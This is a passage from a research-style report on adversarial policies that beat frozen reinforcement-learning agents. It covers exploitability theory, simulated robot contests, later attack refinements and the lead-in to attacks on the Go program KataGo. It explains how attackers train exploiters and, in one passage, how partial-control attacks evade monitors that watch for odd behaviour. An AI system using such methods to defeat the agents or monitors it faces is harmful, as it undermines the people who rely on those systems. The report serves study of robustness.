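# Adversarial policies that beat strong fixed agents, and what they show about unknown future opponents and partners

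## Fixed agents, best responses and exploitability

An adversarial policy is a way of acting trained to make one particular artificial agent fail. To train one, researchers freeze a finished agent so that it no longer learns, then have a second agent play against it repeatedly, rewarding the second agent each time the frozen one loses. The second agent affects its target only by making moves, as any opponent may, without altering its internals or feeding it false data. Researchers have beaten simulated robots and superhuman Go programs in this way, often with adversarial policies that play badly against everyone else. These results bear on whether an agent that does well with every opponent or partner its developers have tried can be expected to do well with one that nobody has met yet. The terms used here come from game theory and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning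 in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards.

### Policies, games and self-play

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in every situation an agent can face. It can be deterministic, like that of a chess program that always plays the same move in a given position, or random, like that of a poker player who bluffs one time in five with a certain hand. Two agents with the same policy behave the same way, even if they acquired it differently.

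The usual model of two agents acting in one world is the two-player Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions for each player, a transition rule $T$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function for each player. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and both players' current actions. Each player tries to maximize its total reward over the game, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less. Shapley (1953) introduced the model in *Stochastic Games*. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* credits him with the first proof that two-player zero-sum games of this kind have an equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only its own policy.

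A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is always the other's loss, as in chess, Go or two-player poker. Driving is not zero-sum, since both drivers lose in a collision. Much of the theory below, and most of the experimental evidence on adversarial policies, concerns zero-sum games, where the worst opponent a player could meet is the opponent who plays best for himself.

Many strong game-playing programs learned through self-play, by playing against current or past copies of themselves. This method supplies an opponent of roughly the right strength at every stage and needs no human games. However, the agent only experiences the opponents that its own training happened to produce, which may be a small fraction of possible opponents. In this report, a counterpart is any opponent or partner that the agent under test interacts with.

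### What changes when one player stops learning

Call the frozen agent the victim, with policy $\pi_\nu$, and the agent that learns against it the adversary, with policy $\pi_\alpha$. From the adversary's side of the board a frozen victim is part of the scenery, like gravity or the shuffling of a deck. In state $s$ the adversary picks an action $a_\alpha$, the victim's action $a_\nu$ comes up with the fixed probability $\pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)$, and the game moves on. Averaging over the victim's possible actions gives a new transition rule with only one decision-maker in it:

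$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$$

The adversary's reward function absorbs the victim in the same way. What remains is a Markov decision process, the standard single-agent problem of reinforcement learning, in which the adversary looks for the policy that maximises its expected total reward

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_\alpha^{(t)}\right]$$

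where $R_\alpha^{(t)}$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number below one, discounts later rewards. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, set up their attacks on simulated robots in exactly these terms. The reduction itself is older: *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) credits it to work by Michael Bowling from 2003. It survives two complications. If the victim has a memory, the state has to include the contents of that memory, and if the game hides information, as poker does, the adversary must act on what it can see. In both cases there is still only one learner.

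The adversary does not need to know $\pi_\nu$, only to play against it and observe the results. But without knowing $\pi_\nu$, it cannot work out $T_\alpha$ even from the complete rules of the game, so it must learn from experience. This is easier than the victim's own training because the adversary faces a fixed opponent, whereas agents that learn together must each adapt to an opponent that keeps changing. In *NashDreamer*, a study of training methods for games with hidden information, Holeček and Lisý (2026) give their attackers a tenth of the training steps used for the most-trained policies they attack, because they consider learning to play against a fixed opponent a single-agent problem and substantially easier than finding an equilibrium.

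Freezing the victim favors the adversary, since a real opponent could adapt, but it matches how people deploy such systems. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, because further training could introduce new faults. Anyone who meets the deployed agent can then learn while it stays fixed.

The best response to a given victim is the policy that solves the adversary's problem exactly, so no other policy scores higher against that victim.

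### The value of a game and the cost of a flaw

Suppose player 1 has to announce a policy in advance and player 2 then picks the best response. Player 1 will choose the policy whose worst case is least bad. The amount player 1 can secure in this way is

$$v_1^* = \max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2} v_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

where $v_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ is player 1's average result when the two policies meet. This amount is the value of the game for player 1. In the finite two-player zero-sum games that concern us, it makes no difference who announces first: if player 2 had to, player 2 could still hold player 1 to exactly the same amount. An optimal policy earns at least the value on average, whoever sits opposite. When both players follow optimal policies they are in a Nash equilibrium.

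Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that guarantee. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write $b(\pi_i)$ for the best response to player $i$'s policy $\pi_i$ and define the shortfall as

$$\delta_i(\pi_i) = v_i^* - v_i\big(\pi_i, b(\pi_i)\big)$$

A worst-case opponent has nothing to gain against a policy with a shortfall of zero. For a pair of policies, one in each seat, researchers add or average the two shortfalls. The values of the two seats cancel in the sum, so it equals the combined winnings of the two best responders, and researchers can compute it without knowing the value of the game. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) uses the average.

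Rock-paper-scissors illustrates these ideas. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The game treats both players alike, so its value is 0, and the optimal policy is to play each move a third of the time. Suppose a player chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. This player scores 0 on average against a copy of itself, as any policy does in a symmetric zero-sum game. It also averages 0 against the uniform player, who wins, loses and ties equally often against any move. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the time and loses a quarter of the time, for an average score of 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round. No opponent can do better (constant rock averages 0, and constant scissors averages −0.25), so constant paper is the best response and the player's exploitability is 0.25.

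Two things in this small case carry over to large ones. The agent's flaw did not show in its scores against itself or against the best player in the game. And the opponent that found the flaw is a terrible player in general, since anyone who notices that it always plays paper can take a full point from it every round. Timbers and colleagues also note that the uniform player only ties with someone who always plays rock, although that person could hardly be easier to beat. Low exploitability is a guarantee against losing, but it does not mean that a policy will make the most of a weak opponent.

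Exploitability has a serious limitation in games like chess and Go, where the result is a win, a loss or perhaps a draw. A strong chess program that plays every position the same way each time might have one losing line, a sequence of moves that always beats it. Its best response plays that sequence and wins every game. The best response to a player who resigns on the first move also wins every game. Timbers and colleagues observe that the two players have the same exploitability, the maximum, though one is obviously better at chess. They sensibly propose also measuring how hard the exploit is to find, for instance by how much training an adversary needs before it starts to win.

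### A trained adversary sets a floor

Computing an exact best response means going through the entire tree of possible games. In Leduc poker, a miniature version with a handful of cards, Timbers and colleagues report that the exact calculation takes 30 microseconds, while their learned approximation takes 150 seconds. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, with around $10^{160}$ decision points, is far too large for an exact calculation. Researchers therefore build or train an opponent, play it against the frozen policy and record what it wins.

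Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, computed lower bounds on the exploitability of poker programs using local best response, a method that needs little computation. The method has access to the frozen program's policy, and after each of the program's bets it uses that policy to work out how likely the program is to hold each possible private hand. It then looks one action ahead, assumes that both sides will check or call from then on, and takes the action with the highest expected winnings. This is a crude but legal way to play, and no legal opponent can win more on average than the worst-case opponent, which is by definition the one that wins the most. The method's average winnings are therefore a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

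In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the top three programs looked very good and nearly equal, with less than 0.024 big blinds a hand separating them in their matches with one another (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand). Lisý and Bowling tested the second- and third-placed programs, along with two older competition entries, against a simple opponent built to exploit them. With 97.5% confidence, they put the exploitability of each at more than 3.18 big blinds a hand, over four times the 0.75 that a player loses by folding every hand.

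If a search fails to find a way to beat an agent, that does not show that the agent can't be beaten. Lisý and Bowling also ran their method on two players about which more was known. One always calls, whatever its cards. The exact best response to it is to wait until all the cards are out and then bet everything if you are more likely than not to hold the better hand. That happens on half the hands, and three quarters of those bets win. The average gain is a quarter of the stack, or about 50 big blinds a hand with stacks of 200. The other player is a large program that does not simplify the cards but plans with only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything.

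| Frozen player | Options given to local best response | Its winnings, in big blinds a hand | True exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always calls | Fold and call only | 0 | About 50 |
| Always calls | Pot-size and all-in bets too, from the first round | 34 | About 50 |
| Always calls | The same bets, in the last two rounds only | 49 | About 50 |
| Full-card program | The program's own four actions, in the last two rounds | −0.54 | At least 2.4 |
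| Full-card program | 56 bet sizes, in the last two rounds | 2.4 | At least 2.4 |

The program's flaw was in how it handled bet sizes it had not planned for, so an attacker restricted to the planned sizes could never exploit it. Someone who ran only the fourth of these tests would have seen the attacker lose half a big blind per hand and might well have concluded that the program was safe.

Giving local best response more actions does not reliably increase its winnings. Against one of the older competition programs, it won 1.05 big blinds a hand with only fold and call, 0.62 with 56 bet sizes in every round, and 5.06 when it could use those bet sizes only in the last two rounds. The method is greedy, and when it can bet early, it does so before it has enough information about the opponent's hand.

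Learned attackers can also miss weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues replaced the poker-specific assumptions of local best response with a neural network and a tree search, both directed at the frozen policy, and compared the two approaches in a simplified no-limit game where they knew the exact exploitability. Against a player who acts at random, the learned attacker recovered 99% of the true exploitability and local best response recovered 65%. Against a player who always calls, the learned attacker recovered 69% and local best response recovered 99%, since its built-in assumption about future play describes that player perfectly. In chess, the learned attacker beat their AlphaZero-style program when the program had trained for 50,000 batches, but not when it had trained for 100,000 or more, though their attack on a Go program succeeded. They favour the explanation that the chess attacker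 never found a first win and so had nothing to learn from. The chess program could beat Stockfish, a standard chess engine, only up to level 5, so it is hard to believe that the extra training had removed every line of play that loses.

Holeček and Lisý freeze a policy, train ten separate attackers against it from each seat, and keep the most successful one. They call the result a "budgeted lower bound", which can be compared only with results obtained on the same budget. For one of their policies in Goofspiel, a 13-card bidding game, the combined estimate for the two seats is 0.168 with the best of the ten attackers but only 0.093 with the average of the ten. They also check whether each attacker does at least as well as the policy does against itself. A best response must meet that mark, because an attacker could always copy the policy, so an attacker that falls below it shows only that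 the search was too short. In *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which deals with much larger groups of agents, the procedure builds three attackers in different ways and keeps the strongest, because a weaker attacker understates what an adversary could gain. These methods still give only lower bounds, and an upper bound requires the exact calculation or a mathematical proof.

### Vulnerability to a particular counterpart

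Exploitability compares a policy with perfect play. People who build and test agents usually have a more modest question, which is whether an agent that did well with everyone they tried will do well with the next counterpart. A partner-specific vulnerability is an avoidable failure against some counterpart outside a reference set, in an agent that does well against every member of that set. This is a working definition rather than an established term, and it leaves two things for the user to specify.

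The reference set might contain past copies of the agent, rival programs or human testers. In the rock-paper-scissors example, suppose it consists of the player itself, the uniform player, constant rock and constant scissors. The player scores 0, 0, 0 and +0.25 a round against them, so it loses to none of them on average. Constant paper, which is outside the set, beats the player by an average of 0.25 a round. If the testers had included constant paper, the same flaw would have been an ordinary known weakness. A claim of this kind therefore means little until one knows who was in the set, and it becomes more interesting as the set grows larger and more varied.

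Recent work by Li and colleagues illustrates that success against one set of opponents does not guarantee low exploitability. Their system uses a language model to write game-playing programs and selects among them by their results against a sequence of frozen opponents, replacing each opponent with a stronger one when the programs stop improving. They did not use exploitability in the selection, but measured it afterwards in small games. Most of what the process had produced lowered exploitability, but adding a component that guesses the opponent's hidden cards from the opponent's behaviour raised it from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in the bluffing game Liar's Dice. They attribute this to the fact that a worst-case opponent can behave deceptively to cause wrong guesses.

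The other term to define is "avoidable". A failure is avoidable only if another available policy would have done much better against the same counterpart. A loss to constant paper meets this condition, since the uniform player would have tied with it on average and constant scissors would have won a point every round. The condition matters most outside zero-sum games. If a task needs two people to lift a table and one of them refuses, no policy the other follows will lift it, so the failure reveals nothing about the willing partner. Similarly, Gleave and colleagues kept to zero-sum games because even the optimal policy may be exploitable in a collaborative activity such as driving.

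Whether a failure counts as avoidable depends on what "available" means. If it includes every possible policy, then a club chess player who loses to a grandmaster has suffered an avoidable failure, because a second grandmaster would not have lost, even though the player simply met a stronger opponent. The notion is useful when the alternative policy is no stronger in general than the agent that failed, and when the counterpart does poorly against others. Gleave and colleagues give a clear example of the first condition. In one of their contests, they blinded a victim to its opponent's position, which made it worse against normal opponents. The blinded version won 99% of its games against an adversary that had beaten the sighted one 86% of the time.

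Partner-specific vulnerability also differs from neural networks' better-known vulnerability to adversarial noise. Pixel changes too small for a person to see can make an image classifier mistake one object for another, and earlier attacks on reinforcement-learning agents altered the agent's observations in much the same way. Those attacks require access to the agent's inputs. An adversarial policy lacks that access and can influence what the victim sees only by acting in their shared environment. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a financial market, where a hostile trader can place orders that appear in a rival's data feed but cannot alter other traders' orders in it.

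By definition, any policy that falls short of optimal has some opponent that can hold it below the value of the game, and almost every policy trained for a large game falls short of optimal. It is therefore unsurprising that a strong Go program or a simulated wrestler has an exploiter, and this fact by itself is not a discovery about modern machine learning.

Three empirical questions remain open. The first is how much computation it takes to find the exploiter. If it takes as much as training the victim did, the flaw may be of little practical concern, but the adversaries of Gleave and colleagues needed less than 3% of the victims' training time. The amount depends on the search method as well as the victim, as the chess result shows, so a high figure may reflect a poor search. The second question is whether the exploiter is weak in general, which would mean that the victim has a flaw that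 much worse players can exploit, rather than that it has met a better player. The third, and the hardest to settle, is whether anyone could have foreseen the exploiter. The designer of a rock-paper-scissors player can list and test every pure strategy, but in a game with $10^{160}$ decision points the reference set is always a tiny sample, chosen by people with their own idea of what an opponent looks like.

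## Adversarial policies in simulated robot contests

Much of the early evidence on adversarial policies comes from simulated robots that wrestle, race and take penalty kicks. Gleave and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments in 2019 and published it at a conference in 2020. The victims were small neural networks by today's standards, and later attacks win more often. The experiment is still worth describing in full because it tested why the victims lost as well as how often.

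### The contests and the victims

The contests take place in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which a program moves a body by applying forces at its joints. Bansal and colleagues built the games in 2018 and released trained agents to play them, so Gleave and colleagues attacked victims that someone else had trained. Each agent observes the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, along with the positions of its opponent's joints. A game that runs out of time without a winner is a draw. They used four games:

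- **Kick and Defend** is a penalty shootout between two humanoid robots. The kicker wins if the ball goes between the posts. Otherwise the goalkeeper wins, provided it has stayed near the goal.
- **You Shall Not Pass** starts with two humanoids facing each other. One tries to run to a finish line behind the other, and the blocker wins if the runner does not get there.
- **Sumo Humans** puts two humanoids in a round arena. A wrestler wins by still standing after its opponent has fallen.
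- **Sumo Ants** has the same rules, but the wrestlers have four-legged "Ant" bodies.

The victims trained in pairs through self-play for 680 to 1,360 million time steps, each against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent. Training against many past versions is supposed to keep an agent from adapting too closely to one opponent. Earlier research had found that agents can adapt so closely to their training partners that they fail against anyone else, but Gleave and colleagues point out that these victims beat a range of opponents.

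Gleave and colleagues changed one rule in the wrestling games. Under the original rules, a wrestler that falls before its opponent touches it gets a draw. They made this a loss, so an adversary can win by getting the victim to fall over without touching it. Some of the adversaries' wins in Sumo might therefore have been draws under the rules the victims trained on.

### The attack

The adversary learned through Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. It received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw, and had no guidance on how to block, kick or wrestle. It could see the victim's actions but not the victim's weights or internal activity.

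The figure of less than 3% of the victim's training counts only one adversary's 20 million time steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. However, Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries for each victim from different random starting points and reported the best one's scores over 1,000 games. The five runs total 100 million steps, which is still only 7% to 15% of what the victim needed, not counting the 100 combinations of settings they tried while tuning the method.

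### What the adversaries did

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary drops to the ground in a contorted position and never stands up. The runner could go past it, but falls over without being touched. The adversary won 86% of its games this way, compared with 47% for the ordinary blocker that had trained alongside the runner.

The adversarial goalkeeper in Kick and Defend never stands up, yet it beat most of the kickers more often than the ordinary goalkeepers did.

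The results in wrestling were weaker. An adversary that falls over in Sumo Humans loses immediately, so it could not win by lying down. It learned to kneel in a stable position in the center of the arena instead. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against the other two victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than the best ordinary opponents did. In Sumo Ants the attack performed poorly. Gleave and colleagues say in their abstract that the adversaries "reliably win", which is fair for the two games where the adversary may lie down but overstates the results in the other two.

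Later researchers who repeated the attack got lower win rates. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran it from eight random starting points in You Shall Not Pass and found an average win rate just above 50%. They attribute the difference from the published figure to the choice of starting points. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, report 51% for the same attack and game. Both rates are barely above the ordinary blocker's.

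These lower figures don't refute the original result, because an attacker can train five adversaries against the runner and keep the best. 86% is therefore a reasonable estimate of what an attacker could achieve with a few days of computing. The average reflects how well a single attempt does, and it suggests that many attempts find only part of the flaw.

### Why the victims lost

Gleave and colleagues tested whether any sufficiently strange opponent would beat the victims, which might never have seen an opponent lying on the ground. They used two opponents that nobody had optimized, one that took random actions and one that applied no force. Each won less than 1% of its games in You Shall Not Pass and in Sumo. A humanoid that applies no force to its joints also ends up on the ground, so the runner's difficulty was with the particular positions and movements the adversary had learned, rather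 than with blockers lying down in general.

The same check gave a different result in Kick and Defend, where the random and limp goalkeepers won 30% to 50% of the time. The kicker's unfamiliarity with such opponents, or its bad kicking, could explain much of the adversary's success in that game.

In a second test, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner to its opponent by replacing what it saw of the opponent with a constant, the opponent's typical starting position. They left the rest of the network alone. The ordinary blocker's win rate rose from 47% to 78%, but against the adversary the blinded runner won 99% of its games. The adversary had evidently been winning through what the runner saw and not by physically obstructing it, since an obstacle would stop a blind runner at least as well as a sighted one. An ideal reasoner never does worse for having more information, because it can ignore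 what doesn't help, but the runner had not learned what to ignore.

Gleave and colleagues say the trend was similar in their other games. Guo, Wu and colleagues repeated the test in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (2021), setting the victim's view of its opponent to zero. They used the original attack and a stronger one of their own, and added the strategy game StarCraft II. The table gives the percentage of games the victim won or drew.

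| Contest | Original attack, victim sighted | Original attack, victim blinded | Stronger attack, victim sighted | Stronger attack, victim blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 45 | 97 | 14 | 94 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 48 | 97 | 26 | 98 |
| Sumo Humans | 65 | 68 | 53 | 67 |
| Sumo Ants | 91 | 95 | 86 | 87 |
| StarCraft II | 64 | 98 | 2 | 24 |

In the first two games, blinding the victim to its opponent protects it almost completely, whichever attack it faces. In Sumo Humans, blinding helps only a little. The adversary there may win mainly by physical means, or being unable to see the opponent may handicap the victim about as much as it protects it. In StarCraft II, the blinded victim almost never lost to the original adversary, so blinding had not crippled it, but it still lost about three quarters of its games to the stronger adversary. The stronger adversary must have been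 doing something besides confusing the victim through its appearance, and may simply have been playing well.

For the third test, Gleave and colleagues recorded the activity of the feed-forward layers in the victim's network, 128 numbers at each time step, over 20,000 steps against an ordinary opponent. They fitted a statistical model to these recordings and used it to estimate how probable the victim's activity was against other opponents. It was least probable against the adversary. Against other ordinary opponents, it was mostly about as probable as in new games against the original one, except in Sumo Humans, where it was as improbable as against an opponent acting at random. In a two-dimensional map of one kicker's network activity, the patterns from games against the adversary were also more widely scattered than those from games against the random opponent.

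However, unusual activity cannot fully explain the victim's losses. The random opponent produced activation patterns only slightly more probable than the adversary's, yet it hardly ever won in You Shall Not Pass. So the victim could still run to the finish line when its network was far from its normal state. The adversary produced states that were both unusual and harmful, but the activation analysis does not show what distinguished them from the harmless ones. Blinding the victim gives more direct evidence because it tests the effect of changing one input, whereas the activation analysis only finds a correlation.

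### Ants, humanoids and dimensionality

Image classifiers seem to be easier to fool when their inputs have more dimensions (separate numbers that an attacker can influence). Gleave and colleagues suspected that the same is true of game-playing policies, so they compared the two wrestling games. The victim observes 24 numbers for the positions of a humanoid opponent's joints but only 15 for an Ant's. The adversaries won much less often in Sumo Ants, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

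This is weak evidence for a general rule because it compares only two bodies, which differ in much more than the number of joints. A robot on four legs is harder to topple than one on two, so the same disruption may topple a humanoid but not an Ant. The victims also came from separate training runs. And if the 24 numbers were what made the humanoid wrestlers vulnerable, blinding the wrestlers should have helped a great deal, but Guo and colleagues found that it didn't help much. A cleaner experiment would keep the body the same and hide the opponent's joints from the victim a few at a time. Blinding the runner in You Shall Not Pass is the extreme case, with every joint hidden. It shows that the victim's view of its opponent matters in that game, but not how vulnerability grows with the number of joints in view.

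The low win rate in Sumo Ants also understates what an adversary can do there. Guo and colleagues kept a version of the original rule, under which the game is a draw if a wrestler falls from the arena without having touched its opponent. Their adversary learned to jump off. It rarely won, but it avoided defeat in about 88% of games, and blinding the victim made no difference because the draw didn't depend on the victim's actions. Presumably no policy could do much about an opponent that leaves at once, so this is a flaw in the game's rules rather than a partner-specific vulnerability.

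### Later attacks

The original attack trained the adversary with an off-the-shelf learning algorithm, using only whether it had won as feedback. Most later work gives the adversary more guidance.

Wu and colleagues rewarded the adversary for disturbing the victim's decisions. Their method assumes that the attacker can see what the victim observes and does, though not the victim's network. From this record it trains two models, $H$, which predicts the victim's next observation $o_\nu$, and $F$, which imitates the victim's policy. Suppose the adversary considers an alternative action $\hat a_\alpha$ at time $t$. The predicted next observation is then $\hat o_\nu^{(t+1)} = H(o_\nu^{(t)}, a_\nu^{(t)}, \hat a_\alpha^{(t)})$, and the method adds to the usual objective a term that the adversary tries to make large:

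$$\big\lVert F(\hat o_\nu^{(t+1)}) - a_\nu^{(t+1)} \big\rVert - \big\lVert \hat o_\nu^{(t+1)} - o_\nu^{(t+1)} \big\rVert$$

The first part measures how much the victim's next action would change, and the second how much its observation would change. The adversary therefore looks for small changes in its own behavior that produce large changes in the victim's. This applies the idea behind adversarial noise in images to moves in a game. The method gives this term more weight when the victim's decision depends heavily on the adversary, and it estimates that dependence from the imitation model $F$.

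In You Shall Not Pass, this raised the average win rate from about 50% to about 60%, and the adversary reached 50% after 11 million steps instead of 20 million. When Wu and colleagues assigned the weights at random, the win rate fell to about 40%, so much of the benefit came from choosing the right moments. Giving the attacker the victim's real network instead of the imitation made almost no difference. An attacker who can only watch the victim play may therefore lose very little without access to the victim's network, at least with networks this small.

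Guo and colleagues addressed a different limitation. The original attack trains the adversary to maximize its own reward, which is equivalent to minimizing the victim's only if the game is strictly zero-sum. Many games are not, even when only one side can win. As Guo and colleagues describe the scoring in You Shall Not Pass, a runner who fails to get past always loses 1,000 points, but the blocker gains 1,000 points only if it is still standing at the end and gets 0 if it has fallen. In StarCraft II players may receive rewards along the way for gathering resources or destroying enemy units, and an adversary can collect plenty of these without doing the victim much harm. Their adversary instead maximizes the difference between the two players' expected rewards,

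$$\max_{\pi_\alpha}\; \big( V_\alpha(s) - V_\nu(s) \big)$$

where $V_\alpha(s)$ and $V_\nu(s)$ are the total rewards that the adversary and the victim can expect from state $s$. In a strictly zero-sum game $V_\nu = -V_\alpha$, so the difference is just twice the adversary's own value and the new objective is the same as the old one. The price is that the attacker must know the victim's rewards as well as its own, and training takes about 1.4 times as long. The gain was largest in StarCraft II, where the adversary won 98% of its games against 31% for the original attack.

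The adversaries that writhe on the floor have an obvious practical weakness, which is that anyone watching would notice. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, remark that a still image is enough to detect them. They consider an attacker with only partial control of an agent, as in a hijacking that meets resistance. At each step the agent follows the attacker's policy $\tilde\pi_\alpha$ with probability $\epsilon$ and its normal policy $\hat\pi_\alpha$ otherwise:

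$$\pi_\alpha(\cdot \mid s) = (1-\epsilon)\,\hat\pi_\alpha(\cdot \mid s) + \epsilon\,\tilde\pi_\alpha(\cdot \mid s)$$

A smaller $\epsilon$ makes the agent's behavior look more normal and also limits the damage. Liu and colleagues prove that if the victim's reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the attack can lower its expected total by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. This bound is too loose to be reassuring in a long game. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value that Gleave and colleagues used in training, the victim's total is at most 100, but the bound is $20{,}000\epsilon$. If the attacker controls more than one step in 200, the bound therefore doesn't rule out a total loss. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be tight when $\gamma$ is close to 1. In their experiments with simulated sumo robots, the partially controlled adversaries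 won as often as unrestricted ones while behaving much less conspicuously. An adversarial policy therefore doesn't have to behave oddly, and a monitor that looks only for odd behavior will miss some attacks.

Jiang and colleagues used a language model to design the adversary's reward. One copy of GPT-4o proposes four reward functions, the researchers' program briefly trains an adversary with each, and a second copy uses the training records to pick the best. The next round's proposals build on that choice, and four rounds are enough. A further stage identifies critical states, where acting at random would harm the victim most, and gives the adversary extra reward for disturbing the victim there. The researchers tested the method on three of the MuJoCo games and three simulated driving tasks. The table gives the attacks' success rates as percentages.

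| Task | Original attack | Guo and colleagues' attack | Reward written by a language model | The same, with critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo Humans | 37 | 51 | 60 | 65 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 51 | 74 | 80 | 85 |
| Kick and Defend | 68 | 80 | 87 | 91 |
| Highway, merging from a ramp | 33 | 38 | 53 | 60 |
| Highway, exit | 28 | 41 | 51 | 55 |
| Highway, cutting in from a ramp | 27 | 33 | 51 | 54 |

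The higher numbers are harder to interpret than the original ones. The reward that the language model wrote for Sumo Humans includes points for standing upright, controlling the ring and destabilizing the opponent, which are all general wrestling skills. An adversary trained on it may beat the victim because it wrestles well. That would be a useful attack, but weaker evidence of a flaw in the victim than a win by an opponent that never gets off the floor. To find out whether the adversary wrestles well or exploits a flaw in this victim, one would have to play it against other wrestlers too.

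In all of these attacks the adversary takes part in the victim's task. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) instead use bystanders as adversaries. A bystander, such as another car on the road, belongs to neither side and influences the victims only through their shared environment. It doesn't know the victims' rewards, so the researchers reward it for visible signs of failure, namely damage to the victims and delays in their task. Because a bystander also sees only part of the scene, a network with a memory estimates this reward from what the bystander has observed so far.

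The bystanders cut the victims' win rates by 87% to 96% on four StarCraft maps, by 80% in a highway driving scenario, and by 40% in an intersection scenario. The attack became easier with more bystanders and when the victims' own task was harder. Testing an agent only against likely opponents and partners can therefore miss failures caused by someone it has no dealings with. However, a fall in the win rate does not show how much of the loss was avoidable. If a car stops across both lanes, for example, the driver behind will be late however well they drive.

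### How good were the victims?

One objection to the MuJoCo results is that the victims were not very good. Gleave and colleagues call them state of the art, which was true for those games in 2019, but give no comparison with human performance. Such a comparison would be hard to make, because people do not normally control a body by setting the force at every joint. Even so, the victims were well below human skill at the tasks themselves. A person would run around an opponent writhing on the ground, and a competent penalty taker would not fail a third of the time against a goalkeeper who has collapsed. On this view, the attacks worked because the victims were immature, and the weakness might disappear with more training, bigger networks or better algorithms.

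Even if the objection is right, these agents looked sound against every ordinary opponent and still had a failure that a much weaker opponent could trigger. The objection also does not explain why the runner, once blinded, won nearly every game against the adversary, since a merely clumsy runner would be clumsy whether or not it could see its opponent. But the objection does limit how far one can generalize, because the experiment does not show whether the flaw is typical of agents trained by self-play or only of those that have not yet learned their game properly.

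The StarCraft II result of Guo and colleagues is some evidence that adversarial policies can beat strong agents. Before the attack, their victim won more than 94% of its games against each of seven scripted opponents, labeled from amateur to elite by the people who released them, so it was better at its game than the kickers were at theirs. An adversary still beat it in 98% of games. But beating scripted opponents doesn't show that the victim could beat good human players, and an adversary that still wins most of its games when the victim can't see it may just be the better player. To settle the question, researchers needed an indisputably strong victim, in a game where people could judge the adversary's skill for themselves.

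## Adversarial policies against superhuman Go programs

The robot contests lacked a strong victim, whereas Go programs have beaten the world's best players since 2016. Anyone who knows Go can also judge whether an adversary's moves are good. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their first adversary, from 2022, won in a way that looks like a scoring technicality. Their next one won by capturing stones, which no scoring rule can undo.

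### Stones, liberties and the final count

Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move once placed, but they can be captured. A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the grid lines. Neighboring stones of the same color form a group and share their liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group is captured and comes off the board, even if it has 60 stones.

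A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it. A group usually lives by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. To capture the group, the opponent would have to fill both eyes, but a stone placed in either one would have no liberties, so the opponent can't fill either. A group is dead if its owner cannot save it. Players rarely capture dead stones, because both sides can see how the fight would end.

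A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree which remaining stones are dead and remove them before counting. Computers need a rule that works without agreement. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a common choice for computer Go, players score a point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point in regions that border only their stones. An empty region that touches both colors counts for neither player. If Black leaves even one stray white stone uncaptured, Black therefore scores nothing for the empty region around it.

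Wang and colleagues used a slightly more lenient version of the rules. Before scoring, it removes stones inside an enemy group that is pass-alive, meaning the group would survive even if its owner passed on every turn. White also receives 6.5 points as compensation for moving second.

### How KataGo chooses a move

David Wu published KataGo in 2019. The program is built around a neural network that takes in a position and the rules in force. One part of the network, the policy network, gives a probability for each possible next move. Another part, the value network, estimates the chance of winning. The two share most of their layers.

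KataGo can play a move straight from the policy network or search first. Its method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each round starts from the current position and walks down the tree. Where it is KataGo's turn at a position $x$, the walk goes to the next position $c$ with the highest

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\hat\pi(c \mid x)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

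Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value of the positions examined so far from $c$ onward, $\hat\pi(c \mid x)$ is the policy network's probability for the move, $S$ counts the positions examined from a given point onward, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favors moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favors moves that the policy network rates highly but the search has barely explored. On the opponent's turns, the walk instead favors moves that are worst for KataGo. When the walk reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates that position, and the result changes the averages above it.

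KataGo's search is measured in visits, the number of positions it examines before a move. When the visits run out, KataGo usually plays the move it has explored most.

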